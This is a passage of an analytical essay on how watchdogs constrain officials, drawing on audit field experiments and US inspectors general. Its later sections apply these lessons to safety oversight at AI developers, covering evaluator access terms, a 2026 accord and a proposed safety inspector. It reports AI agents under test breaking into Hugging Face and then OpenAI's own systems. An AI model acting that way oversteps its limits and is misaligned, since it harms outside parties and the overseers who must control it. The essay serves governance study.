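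Researchers would have to measure each watchdog's outside support before any attack. They could count the kinds of groups that relied on its reports or spoke up for its budget in the years before a hostile ruler came to power, and note which groups had votes or money the ruler needed. Then they could see which watchdogs the ruler attacked, and how.

The American dismissals don't settle whether reputation protects a watchdog, even though the president, the date and the law were the same for everyone. Trump spared only two inspectors general, Michael Horowitz at the Justice Department and Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security, and two are too few to show why. Horowitz was probably the best-known IG in the country, but he had also pleased Republicans in 2019 with a report on the FBI's mistakes in monitoring a former Trump campaign adviser. Cuffari had mainly angered Democrats. Trump may have kept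 them because he thought they were useful to him, or at least harmless, rather than because he worried about who would defend them.

A better comparison would use cases where the supporters' power changes and the watchdog's reputation doesn't. One such case is Poland in October 2019, when PiS lost its Senate majority in an election that had little to do with Bodnar, the ombudsman. His reputation was the same after the election as before it, but with three more Senate seats, PiS could have installed its own candidate the following autumn.

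Researchers could collect other elections in which a government narrowly won or lost the votes it needed to replace a watchdog. If watchdogs do much better after the narrow losses, their supporters' formal power matters. To test whether reputation also helps, researchers could compare famous and obscure watchdogs whose reports were equally damaging, looking only at the narrow wins, where supporters have no veto. If the famous ones last no longer, reputation offers little protection when supporters lack the votes to block a removal.

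## Does oversight change what officials do?

A watchdog can keep its post, its budget and its access to the files and still have little effect on how officials behave. Much depends on what a dishonest official expects to happen to him. Economists often treat this as a calculation, in which he steals if

gain > chance of an audit × chance that the audit exposes him × penalty

Suppose an official in charge of building a road could steal $10,000. If exposed, he would lose his job and his standing, which together are worth $60,000 to him. The numbers in this table are invented.

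| Situation | Chance of audit | Chance of exposure if audited | Expected penalty | Does he steal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits are rare | 4% | 25% | $600 | Yes |
| An audit is certain | 100% | 25% | $15,000 | No |
| An audit is certain, but the auditors can rarely prove anything | 100% | 10% | $6,000 | Yes |
| An audit is certain, but the official picks and pays the auditor | 100% | 2% | $1,200 | Yes |

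Because the terms multiply, a large increase in one achieves little while another is close to zero.

State auditors and inspectors general (IGs) can mostly raise the chance of an audit, by auditing more often, and the chance of exposure, by getting better access to records. An ombudsman raises the chance of exposure when a victim knows about the wrong and complains, but the penalty is usually just public criticism. Courts of audit and Chinese discipline commissions can impose penalties themselves, while other watchdogs need prosecutors, voters or superiors to do so. Independence matters mainly for the chance of exposure, because an auditor who finds a theft may still leave it out of the report.

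The calculation could also fail altogether. If auditors take bribes, more audits might only mean that the thief has to share the money.

### Digging up roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in Java that raised the chance of a government audit from the usual 4 percent or so to near certainty. In 2003, 608 villages were about to build a road with government money, typically about $8,800. Olken randomly chose areas containing 283 of the villages and told people there, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

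Officials do not record what they steal, so Olken had engineers dig ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows off the truck even on an honest project, so they built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

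About 28 percent of the road money was missing in villages that faced only the usual small risk of an audit, compared with 19 percent in villages that expected one. Olken puts the overall reduction at about eight percentage points, or close to a third. The size of the effect is uncertain. When he compared villages only with others in the same district and at the same stage of the programme, the reduction for the roads alone was under five points and could have been due to chance. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

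Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found fault with 90 percent of the villages, but mostly for incomplete receipts or badly kept ledgers, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare, so officials who stole were unlikely to be caught and punished even though an audit was certain. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of the money went missing in their villages when an audit was coming.

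Some officials may have switched to a safer way of profiting from the road. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. About 30 percent of all households had such work. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who was related to whom. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, rather than officials trusting their relatives to work hard, because he found no significant rise in hiring among villagers with many other social ties, who should have been reliable for similar reasons.

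### Why villagers caught stolen wages but not missing rocks

Olken also tested "fire alarm" oversight by villagers. In Java it is rude to attend a village meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides whom to invite. Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations per village to the meetings where officials account for the money. In some villages they also handed out an anonymous comment form.

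Attendance rose by about 40 percent, mostly among ordinary villagers, but the share of money missing fell by only two or three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the cost.

The villagers' opinions about corruption matched the evidence on materials better than the evidence on wages, so ignorance probably wasn't the main reason. A worker who discovers that officials billed the project for his unpaid labour can demand the money. If he spends his evening proving that the road is short of gravel, he angers the village head for a slightly better road that everyone shares. This supports the earlier argument for patrols where a loss is spread thinly over many people.

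The comment forms had some effect, but only when schools distributed them. Otherwise village officials could steer them towards their supporters.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. The federal comptroller's office, the CGU, sends a team of 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality for a week or two, then publishes the report online and forwards it to prosecutors, the police and the local council.

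The lottery created a natural experiment by deciding at random which voters would see an audit before the October 2004 municipal elections. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007) compared mayors whose towns the CGU had audited before the election with those whose towns it audited afterwards. J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil* gives the sample as 373 municipalities. The audits reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 percent, and by more in places with a local radio station. The published article compares places with the same levels of reported corruption, so the difference should reflect what voters knew rather than what the mayors had done.

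Voters punished mayors for corruption, at least when someone told them what the auditors had found. It is less clear whether this makes the next mayor steal less.

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) used the CGU's audit lotteries from 2006 to 2013 to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Auditors found about 8 percent less corruption in the municipalities that had been audited before.

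This result is puzzling because both groups faced the same odds of another audit. But mayors could not know those odds. The government held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, so mayors had to guess, and being audited probably led them to guess higher. Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours. In places with local media, an audit in one more neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5 percent.

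Fear of prosecution seems to have mattered most. An audit made later legal action against corruption in the town about 20 percent more likely, and Avis and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the fall in corruption to the threat of legal action and much less to elections. That estimate depends on a detailed model of how mayors and voters think, so it is less secure than the 8 percent. But it fits the rise in the number of Brazilian mayors convicted of misconduct, from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009.

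The study counts only the irregularities that auditors found, so a mayor who had learned to hide his thefts would look honest. Avis and colleagues tested whether this was happening and found no evidence that it was. Fear of prosecution gives officials a reason to stop stealing but doesn't teach them to manage services, and the audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as badly stored medicines or improperly completed forms.

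A smaller Brazilian experiment, by Zamboni and Litschig, directly changed the chance of an audit. In May 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised each one's chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points. According to Avis and colleagues, the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent. A government may therefore get much of the benefit of audits without auditing every municipality.

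### Changing who pays the auditor

Audits were already frequent in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year, who visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the scheme had safeguards: the board had to recertify auditors every two years, an audit firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

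Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

With the board's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

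Near the end, the colleges also made secret checks at plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, but the checks found that 59 percent of plants exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

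The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

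The board's penalties explain this pattern well, because a very dirty plant risked much more by reporting honestly than a slightly dirty one did. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

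### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked?

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some weaker evidence on the separate parts:

| Change | What it was meant to prevent | Evidence for its own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor | None |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Plants paying for a good result, or too little for real tests | None, though extra income alone cannot explain why the same firms behaved differently at different plants |
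| Surprise repeat readings | Auditors inventing figures | Tentative: under the old rules, firms that had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately |
| Bonus for accuracy | Honest auditors earning no more than dishonest ones | Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but the timing was not random |

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If the state assigned auditors but nobody checked their work, plants could still bribe them. If colleges checked readings but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. Higher pay without checks would probably just make lying more profitable.

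The reform looks worth its cost. A tentative estimate puts the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, though it leaves out some of what plants spent on cleaning up.

Two years may be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors they checked. Smoke is also easier to check than most of what government watchdogs examine. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a second interviewer can't count on a frightened witness to give the same answer. Auditors may need to stay for several years to learn a complicated set of books, which makes frequent random reassignment less practical.

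### Audits that wear off or backfire

Puerto Rico's results are less encouraging than Brazil's. In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) compared municipalities whose audit reports came out just before an election with those whose reports came out afterwards. Pre-election reports reduced corruption in the short term, but the improvement was gone by later rounds of audits. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian audits are random, so politicians cannot predict them. A mayor who knows roughly when auditors will arrive can avoid corruption for that period and resume it after they leave.

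In Chile, audits seem to have made some purchasing worse. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2017) compares public bodies with almost the same score under the national comptroller's scoring rule, some of which were much more likely to be audited than others. After an audit, public bodies used fewer competitive auctions and bought more goods directly from a chosen supplier.

The audits gave officials a reason to buy directly from suppliers instead of holding auctions, which are one of the main defences against favouritism. Auditors checked each step of an auction, including the published criteria, deadlines and scoring committee, while a direct purchase had fewer steps to get wrong. A hospital manager who ran an honest auction could therefore end up with more recorded faults than one who bought directly from a friend.

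These results suggest that Chile's auditors should choose their checks by how much harm a fault could do, rather than by how many rules there are to check, though they don't show that Chile should audit less. The hiring of relatives in Java suggests a similar problem, because officials there also seem to have moved towards whatever the auditors were not examining.

### More audits, or more independent auditors?

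Of these studies, only the one in Gujarat changed how much auditors depended on the people they examined. It also introduced closer checking and better incentives at the same time, so it doesn't show what independence would do by itself. The experiment shows that honest people are not enough, since the same firms filed more false reports when the plant paid them.

None of the studies from Java, Brazil, Chile and Puerto Rico compares a protected auditor with one whom the official could dismiss. The Javanese villages all had the same audit agency, and Olken changed only how likely it was to visit. In Brazil, the lottery changed which towns the auditors visited and when, but not whom they worked for. The Chilean and Puerto Rican studies also concern the presence and timing of audits.

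The Indonesian and Brazilian auditors also worked for a central government and examined local officials, much as Ming censors did in the provinces. A village head in Java could not cut the auditors' budget. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that a government can restrain its subordinates, but little evidence about whether a watchdog can restrain the people who control it. Testing that with a similar experiment is unlikely, because a president would have to let researchers choose at random whether his own inspectors could be independent.

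### Inspectors general and secret programmes

For IGs, the best evidence comes from case studies. Shirin Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013) examined IG reviews of American national security practices after the September 11 attacks. The strongest reviews revealed much about secret practices and identified breaches of the law that had never reached a court. They much less often led to relief for victims or consequences for senior officials.

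One example is the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand phone or financial records without a judge's approval. The people whose records the FBI took usually did not find out. Congress ordered a review, and in March 2007 Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, reported that the FBI had repeatedly broken the rules and had also obtained phone records with letters claiming emergencies that often did not exist. The FBI stopped using the emergency letters and tightened its procedures.

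Fine raised the chance of exposure for a practice that almost nobody outside the FBI could have examined, even though the president could have dismissed him. But if senior officials rarely suffer when an IG exposes them, we would expect them to take similar risks again. They may fix the exposed procedure and be less careful about the next one.

Case studies like these cannot show what would have happened without the IG. Newspapers, courts and members of Congress were also pressing the agencies, so the agencies might have changed some rules anyway. But many of those critics relied on facts that only the IG had been able to get.

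### Do IGs really save $18 for every dollar they cost?

IGs often defend their work with a figure for money saved. For the 2024 financial year, the federal IGs claimed a combined financial impact of $71 billion on budgets of $3.9 billion, or about 18 to 1. Cornett notes that the Senate Democrats' report that used this figure did not spell out a formula, but she describes what went into the $71 billion.

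Part of the total is money from investigations, such as fines, settlements and restitution. The rest is savings that auditors have identified. These include "questioned costs", which are payments that auditors think were improper, unnecessary or poorly documented, and "funds put to better use", which is money an agency could save by following the auditors' advice.

Suppose auditors question $1 million that a department paid for training courses nobody seems to have attended, and the audit cost $100,000. The apparent return is 10 to 1. If the contractor has gone bankrupt and the department recovers only $200,000, the real return is 2 to 1. If invoices turn up later and prove that the courses took place, the audit saved nothing.

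The money from investigations is more certain, but IGs usually share the work with prosecutors and other investigators, and some cases might have succeeded without the IG. The Defense Department's IG, for example, took part in an investigation of the arms manufacturer Raytheon that led to a $950 million judgment. A few huge cases can also change the ratio greatly from year to year.

The same method leaves out some benefits. If a contractor sends honest invoices because he fears an audit, there is no questioned cost to count. In the Javanese villages, much of the improvement came before the final audits, which suggests that this kind of deterrence can be large. So the true ratio could be higher than 18 to 1 as well as lower.

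The Senate Democrats also compared $175 billion in potential savings that the dismissed IGs had identified with the $150 billion Elon Musk was then projecting for his Department of Government Efficiency. The comparison was effective politics, but neither figure measured money the government had recovered. Musk's figures had other problems, including an $8 million contract that his team listed as $8 billion.

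The ratio is also an average, so Congress can't use it to estimate what another million dollars for IGs would bring in. IGs presumably pursue many of the most promising cases first. For the same reason, multiplying the lost spending on audits by 18 wouldn't show what the fall in IG reports since 2025 has cost.

The ratio could also distort an IG's priorities if Congress took it too seriously. An IG could improve the ratio by pursuing big contractors and neglecting prisons, because stopping guards from beating prisoners saves the government very little money. IGs could make the claim more useful by reporting, a few years after each audit, how much the agency had actually recovered or stopped spending.

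## What this suggests for safety oversight inside AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems mostly do their own safety testing. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, employees test whether a new model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT) could help someone hack into a bank or make a biological weapon, and whether it does things nobody asked it to do. A bad result can delay a product worth billions of dollars, and the managers who want to sell it control the testers' jobs, budgets and computers.

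These testers are in a weaker position than an inspector general (IG), who can go to Congress. If the chief executive ignores a tester, a confidentiality agreement may bar the tester from telling anyone outside the company.

### Policies, boards and a trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out what protections it will use as its models become more dangerous. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees compliance. Staff can report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer can go to the board.

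But the company can rewrite the policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model with third-level protections without having done everything it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth. The change may have been sensible, because the company knew more by then, but an officer who enforces a policy can't object to a breach once managers have removed the rule.

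Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds special shares that let it elect a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, but the Trust has no inspectors and depends on what directors and managers tell it. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

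OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can order the company to hold back a model. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that kept safety decisions under the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors those commitments, argues that the nonprofit is therefore responsible for OpenAI's safety failures. That seems right, but the committee's directors work part-time and can only stop a release if someone tells them what is wrong.

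Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework has councils of senior staff review the plans for dangerous models, while Meta's leaves the decision to its senior managers. Neither framework gives the job to someone the company didn't choose.

### An auditor who works for the board

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed that AI developers employ internal auditors, as banks and other large companies already do. Internal auditors report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Engineers would train a model, a safety team would test it, and the auditors would check whether the tests were adequate. The auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

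Schuett acknowledged that internal auditors slow work down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they are good enough to spot a weak practice. They are also limited if the directors themselves want to hurry, because they can tell the board that a test was worthless but have no one else to report to if the board launches the product anyway.

Later proposals rely more on outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest is a short audit that relies heavily on what the company provides, and the highest is designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Most arrangements companies have accepted so far are closer to the lowest level.

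### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would report incidents, examine how Anthropic trained its models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, in a pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

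On 29 September the leaders of both companies, along with those of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other people's systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
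- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody acts on the findings.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

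The board committee is the weak point, because every report under the accord ends up there and nobody outside the company has a right to read it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, as its first evaluator with this kind of access. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content.

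Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of its information would help malicious actors or competitors. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could lose business over a harsh report, though it is too big to depend on a single client. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which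 they have other significant commercial dealings.

Gyges thinks even METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also points out, correctly, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, but he wrote before the companies had announced the terms. If Anthropic sent METR away now, METR could say so and many people would ask why, which is a real deterrent, but only for as long as people care.

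### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as part of its work under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors can see unreleased models and internal records that outsiders rarely get, but their access falls well short of what Altman promised.

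In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee.

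Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in the largest of one particular kind of OpenAI training run, and is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

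The rules on talking to staff are the most worrying part. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may therefore have to reveal that an employee wants to talk, whereas an IG has to protect the identity of an employee who calls the hotline. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

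Employees may already be nervous about speaking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an assessor who hears only from approved employees is unlikely to learn how common that fear is.

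None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He still welcomes them because OpenAI invited the assessors voluntarily. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described a programme in which outside experts mainly tested models and checked claims about safeguards. The new assessors can also look at how OpenAI trains its models, which is a considerable improvement.

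### What the law requires

A 2025 California law protects employees responsible for assessing serious AI risks when they report a danger. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on their report, and inform directors every quarter. The protection covers reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it may not help an employee who reports to a private evaluator.

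Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they will have the same incentive as the polluting factories in Gujarat to look for lenient ones. California has also passed a law to create a register of AI auditors, which could make it easier to see who is doing the audits.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

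The table applies the same design questions to these arrangements as to government watchdogs. It leaves out Anthropic's Trust, which chooses directors but doesn't examine the company's work.

| | Who appoints and removes? | What may it see? | Who pays? | May it publish? | What can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Reports from staff and assessors | OpenAI | No general duty to publish | Can hold back a model |
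| Internal auditors, as Schuett proposes | The board | The company's records and staff | The company | Normally only to the board | Nothing directly |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, which can end the arrangement | Roughly what its risk assessors see, with exceptions | METR, which takes no payment for assessments | Yes, with narrow redactions | Nothing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the staff | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Yes, but not on internal-only models; OpenAI may redact | Nothing; it can complain to the board committee |
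| Outside auditor under the accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing directly; the board committee must see that the company fixes problems |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Documents and models, on request | The EU | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Can require changes and impose fines |

The private watchdogs with the most access to information can't compel anything. OpenAI's committee has real power, but it is part of the organisation it oversees and relies on others for its information.

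### The Hugging Face inquiries

OpenAI had let outsiders investigate a serious failure before it signed these agreements. In July 2026, it was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on its own investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

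OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood for a two-day visit. They went back twice, for six days in all, partly because they had told OpenAI that its data was incomplete. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The three investigators had access to extensive material, including about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read it all in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. More time or more investigators would have helped.

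The limits on their remit mattered more than the shortage of time. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not judge whether managers had taken sensible precautions or responded well.

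OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published analysis. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone. They state at the top of the published report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

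These terms were still better than those METR had accepted two months earlier. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR (2026), an evaluation of one of OpenAI's models published that June.

In a footnote, Wijk and his co-authors write that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything important. But investigators who need to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, as does an ombudsman seeking re-election.

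Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the point about control is sound.

METR has since asked companies to track incidents like this one and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Those claims are unproven, but the lawsuit lets the state seek documents and testimony that OpenAI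 could refuse to give investigators it had invited in.

### A safety inspector for an AI company

To avoid the worst of these problems, a developer could create the post of safety inspector, with the following rules.

An outside panel proposes three candidates, and the independent directors choose one for a single six-year term. The inspector may not own shares in any AI developer, or work for one within two years of leaving the post. The directors can dismiss the inspector only for misconduct or incapacity, and only after an outside arbitrator has heard the case. Unlike Sierra Leone's auditor-general, the inspector keeps the job, system access and staff until the arbitrator decides.

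The inspector's budget is a set percentage of what the company spends on computing. If the company spends $10 billion a year and the rate is 0.2 percent, for example, the office gets $20 million a year, enough for 40 people at an average cost of $500,000. The company pays three years in advance into an account it doesn't control. If its computing spending doubles, its next payments double.

The inspector's staff can read code, training records and internal messages, and can interview any employee alone. They can't see customers' data or lawyers' advice. The system records every search so the company can check for misuse.

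The inspector sends findings to the chief executive and the independent directors at the same time. If the inspector reports a serious danger, the chief executive and directors must pass the report to a public authority within seven days, with their comments but without changes. The inspector also publishes a report twice a year. The company can remove only information on a short list agreed in advance, such as instructions that would help a hacker, and an outside referee settles disputes within ten days.

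The inspector cannot stop a training run or a product launch. The directors must answer each recommendation in writing, and the inspector can make any refusal public.

Finally, the company must not be able to cancel these arrangements when they become inconvenient. It could put the rules in a binding agreement with a state attorney general, who would have to consent to any change. Attorneys general already obtained commitments from OpenAI in 2025 about how it makes safety decisions.

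### Where it would fail

An engineer might tell the inspector that managers have turned off a safety monitor to finish a training run on time. The inspector's staff could check the records that afternoon, then interview two more engineers and warn the chief executive and the directors the next day. Up to this point, an internal inspector works much better than an outside evaluation would, because an outside evaluator might never have met the engineer.

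But the run may have only four days left. If the chief executive disputes the finding and the directors ask for more information, training will finish before the seven days run out. Giving the inspector power to halt the run would solve this, but it would let one unelected person stop work that costs millions of dollars a day, on evidence that might be wrong. A possible compromise is to let the inspector order a 48-hour pause, which the directors could cancel by a recorded vote. This would deal with an emergency, but not with directors who agree with the chief executive.

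Managers who know that the inspector reads their messages may also stop writing things down. An inspector can interview people about a conversation, but this takes longer, and two witnesses may remember it differently.

A company can also buy out its inspectors, which government departments can rarely do. It might hire away the best investigators at several times their pay. The two-year ban would help if it covered the whole staff, though it would also put off good applicants. A developer could also buy the firm that evaluates it. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to silence Goodfire, whose work is useful to it, but an evaluator that might receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

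The attorney general is the last safeguard and may not act. A state that depends on the company's taxes might agree to weaken the rules, and a new attorney general might have other priorities. The company may not need the state's consent to escape the rules if it can move the dangerous work to a subsidiary that the agreement doesn't cover.

### How a company differs from a government department

An IG can, at least in principle, turn to a legislature, but a company's directors answer mainly to shareholders, who may profit from a faster launch. A chief executive who weighs the consequences as a ruler might would therefore want to know which of the inspector's supporters could hurt the company. The most important might be its own engineers, because they are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor. OpenAI's dismissals in October are therefore more troubling, whatever the reason for them,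 because frightened employees are less likely to defend an inspector.

Trade secrets are also harder to manage than most government secrets. An IG's staff work for one government, but METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, and METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This is reasonable, but evaluators may need the very information a company wants to keep secret in order to judge the risk.

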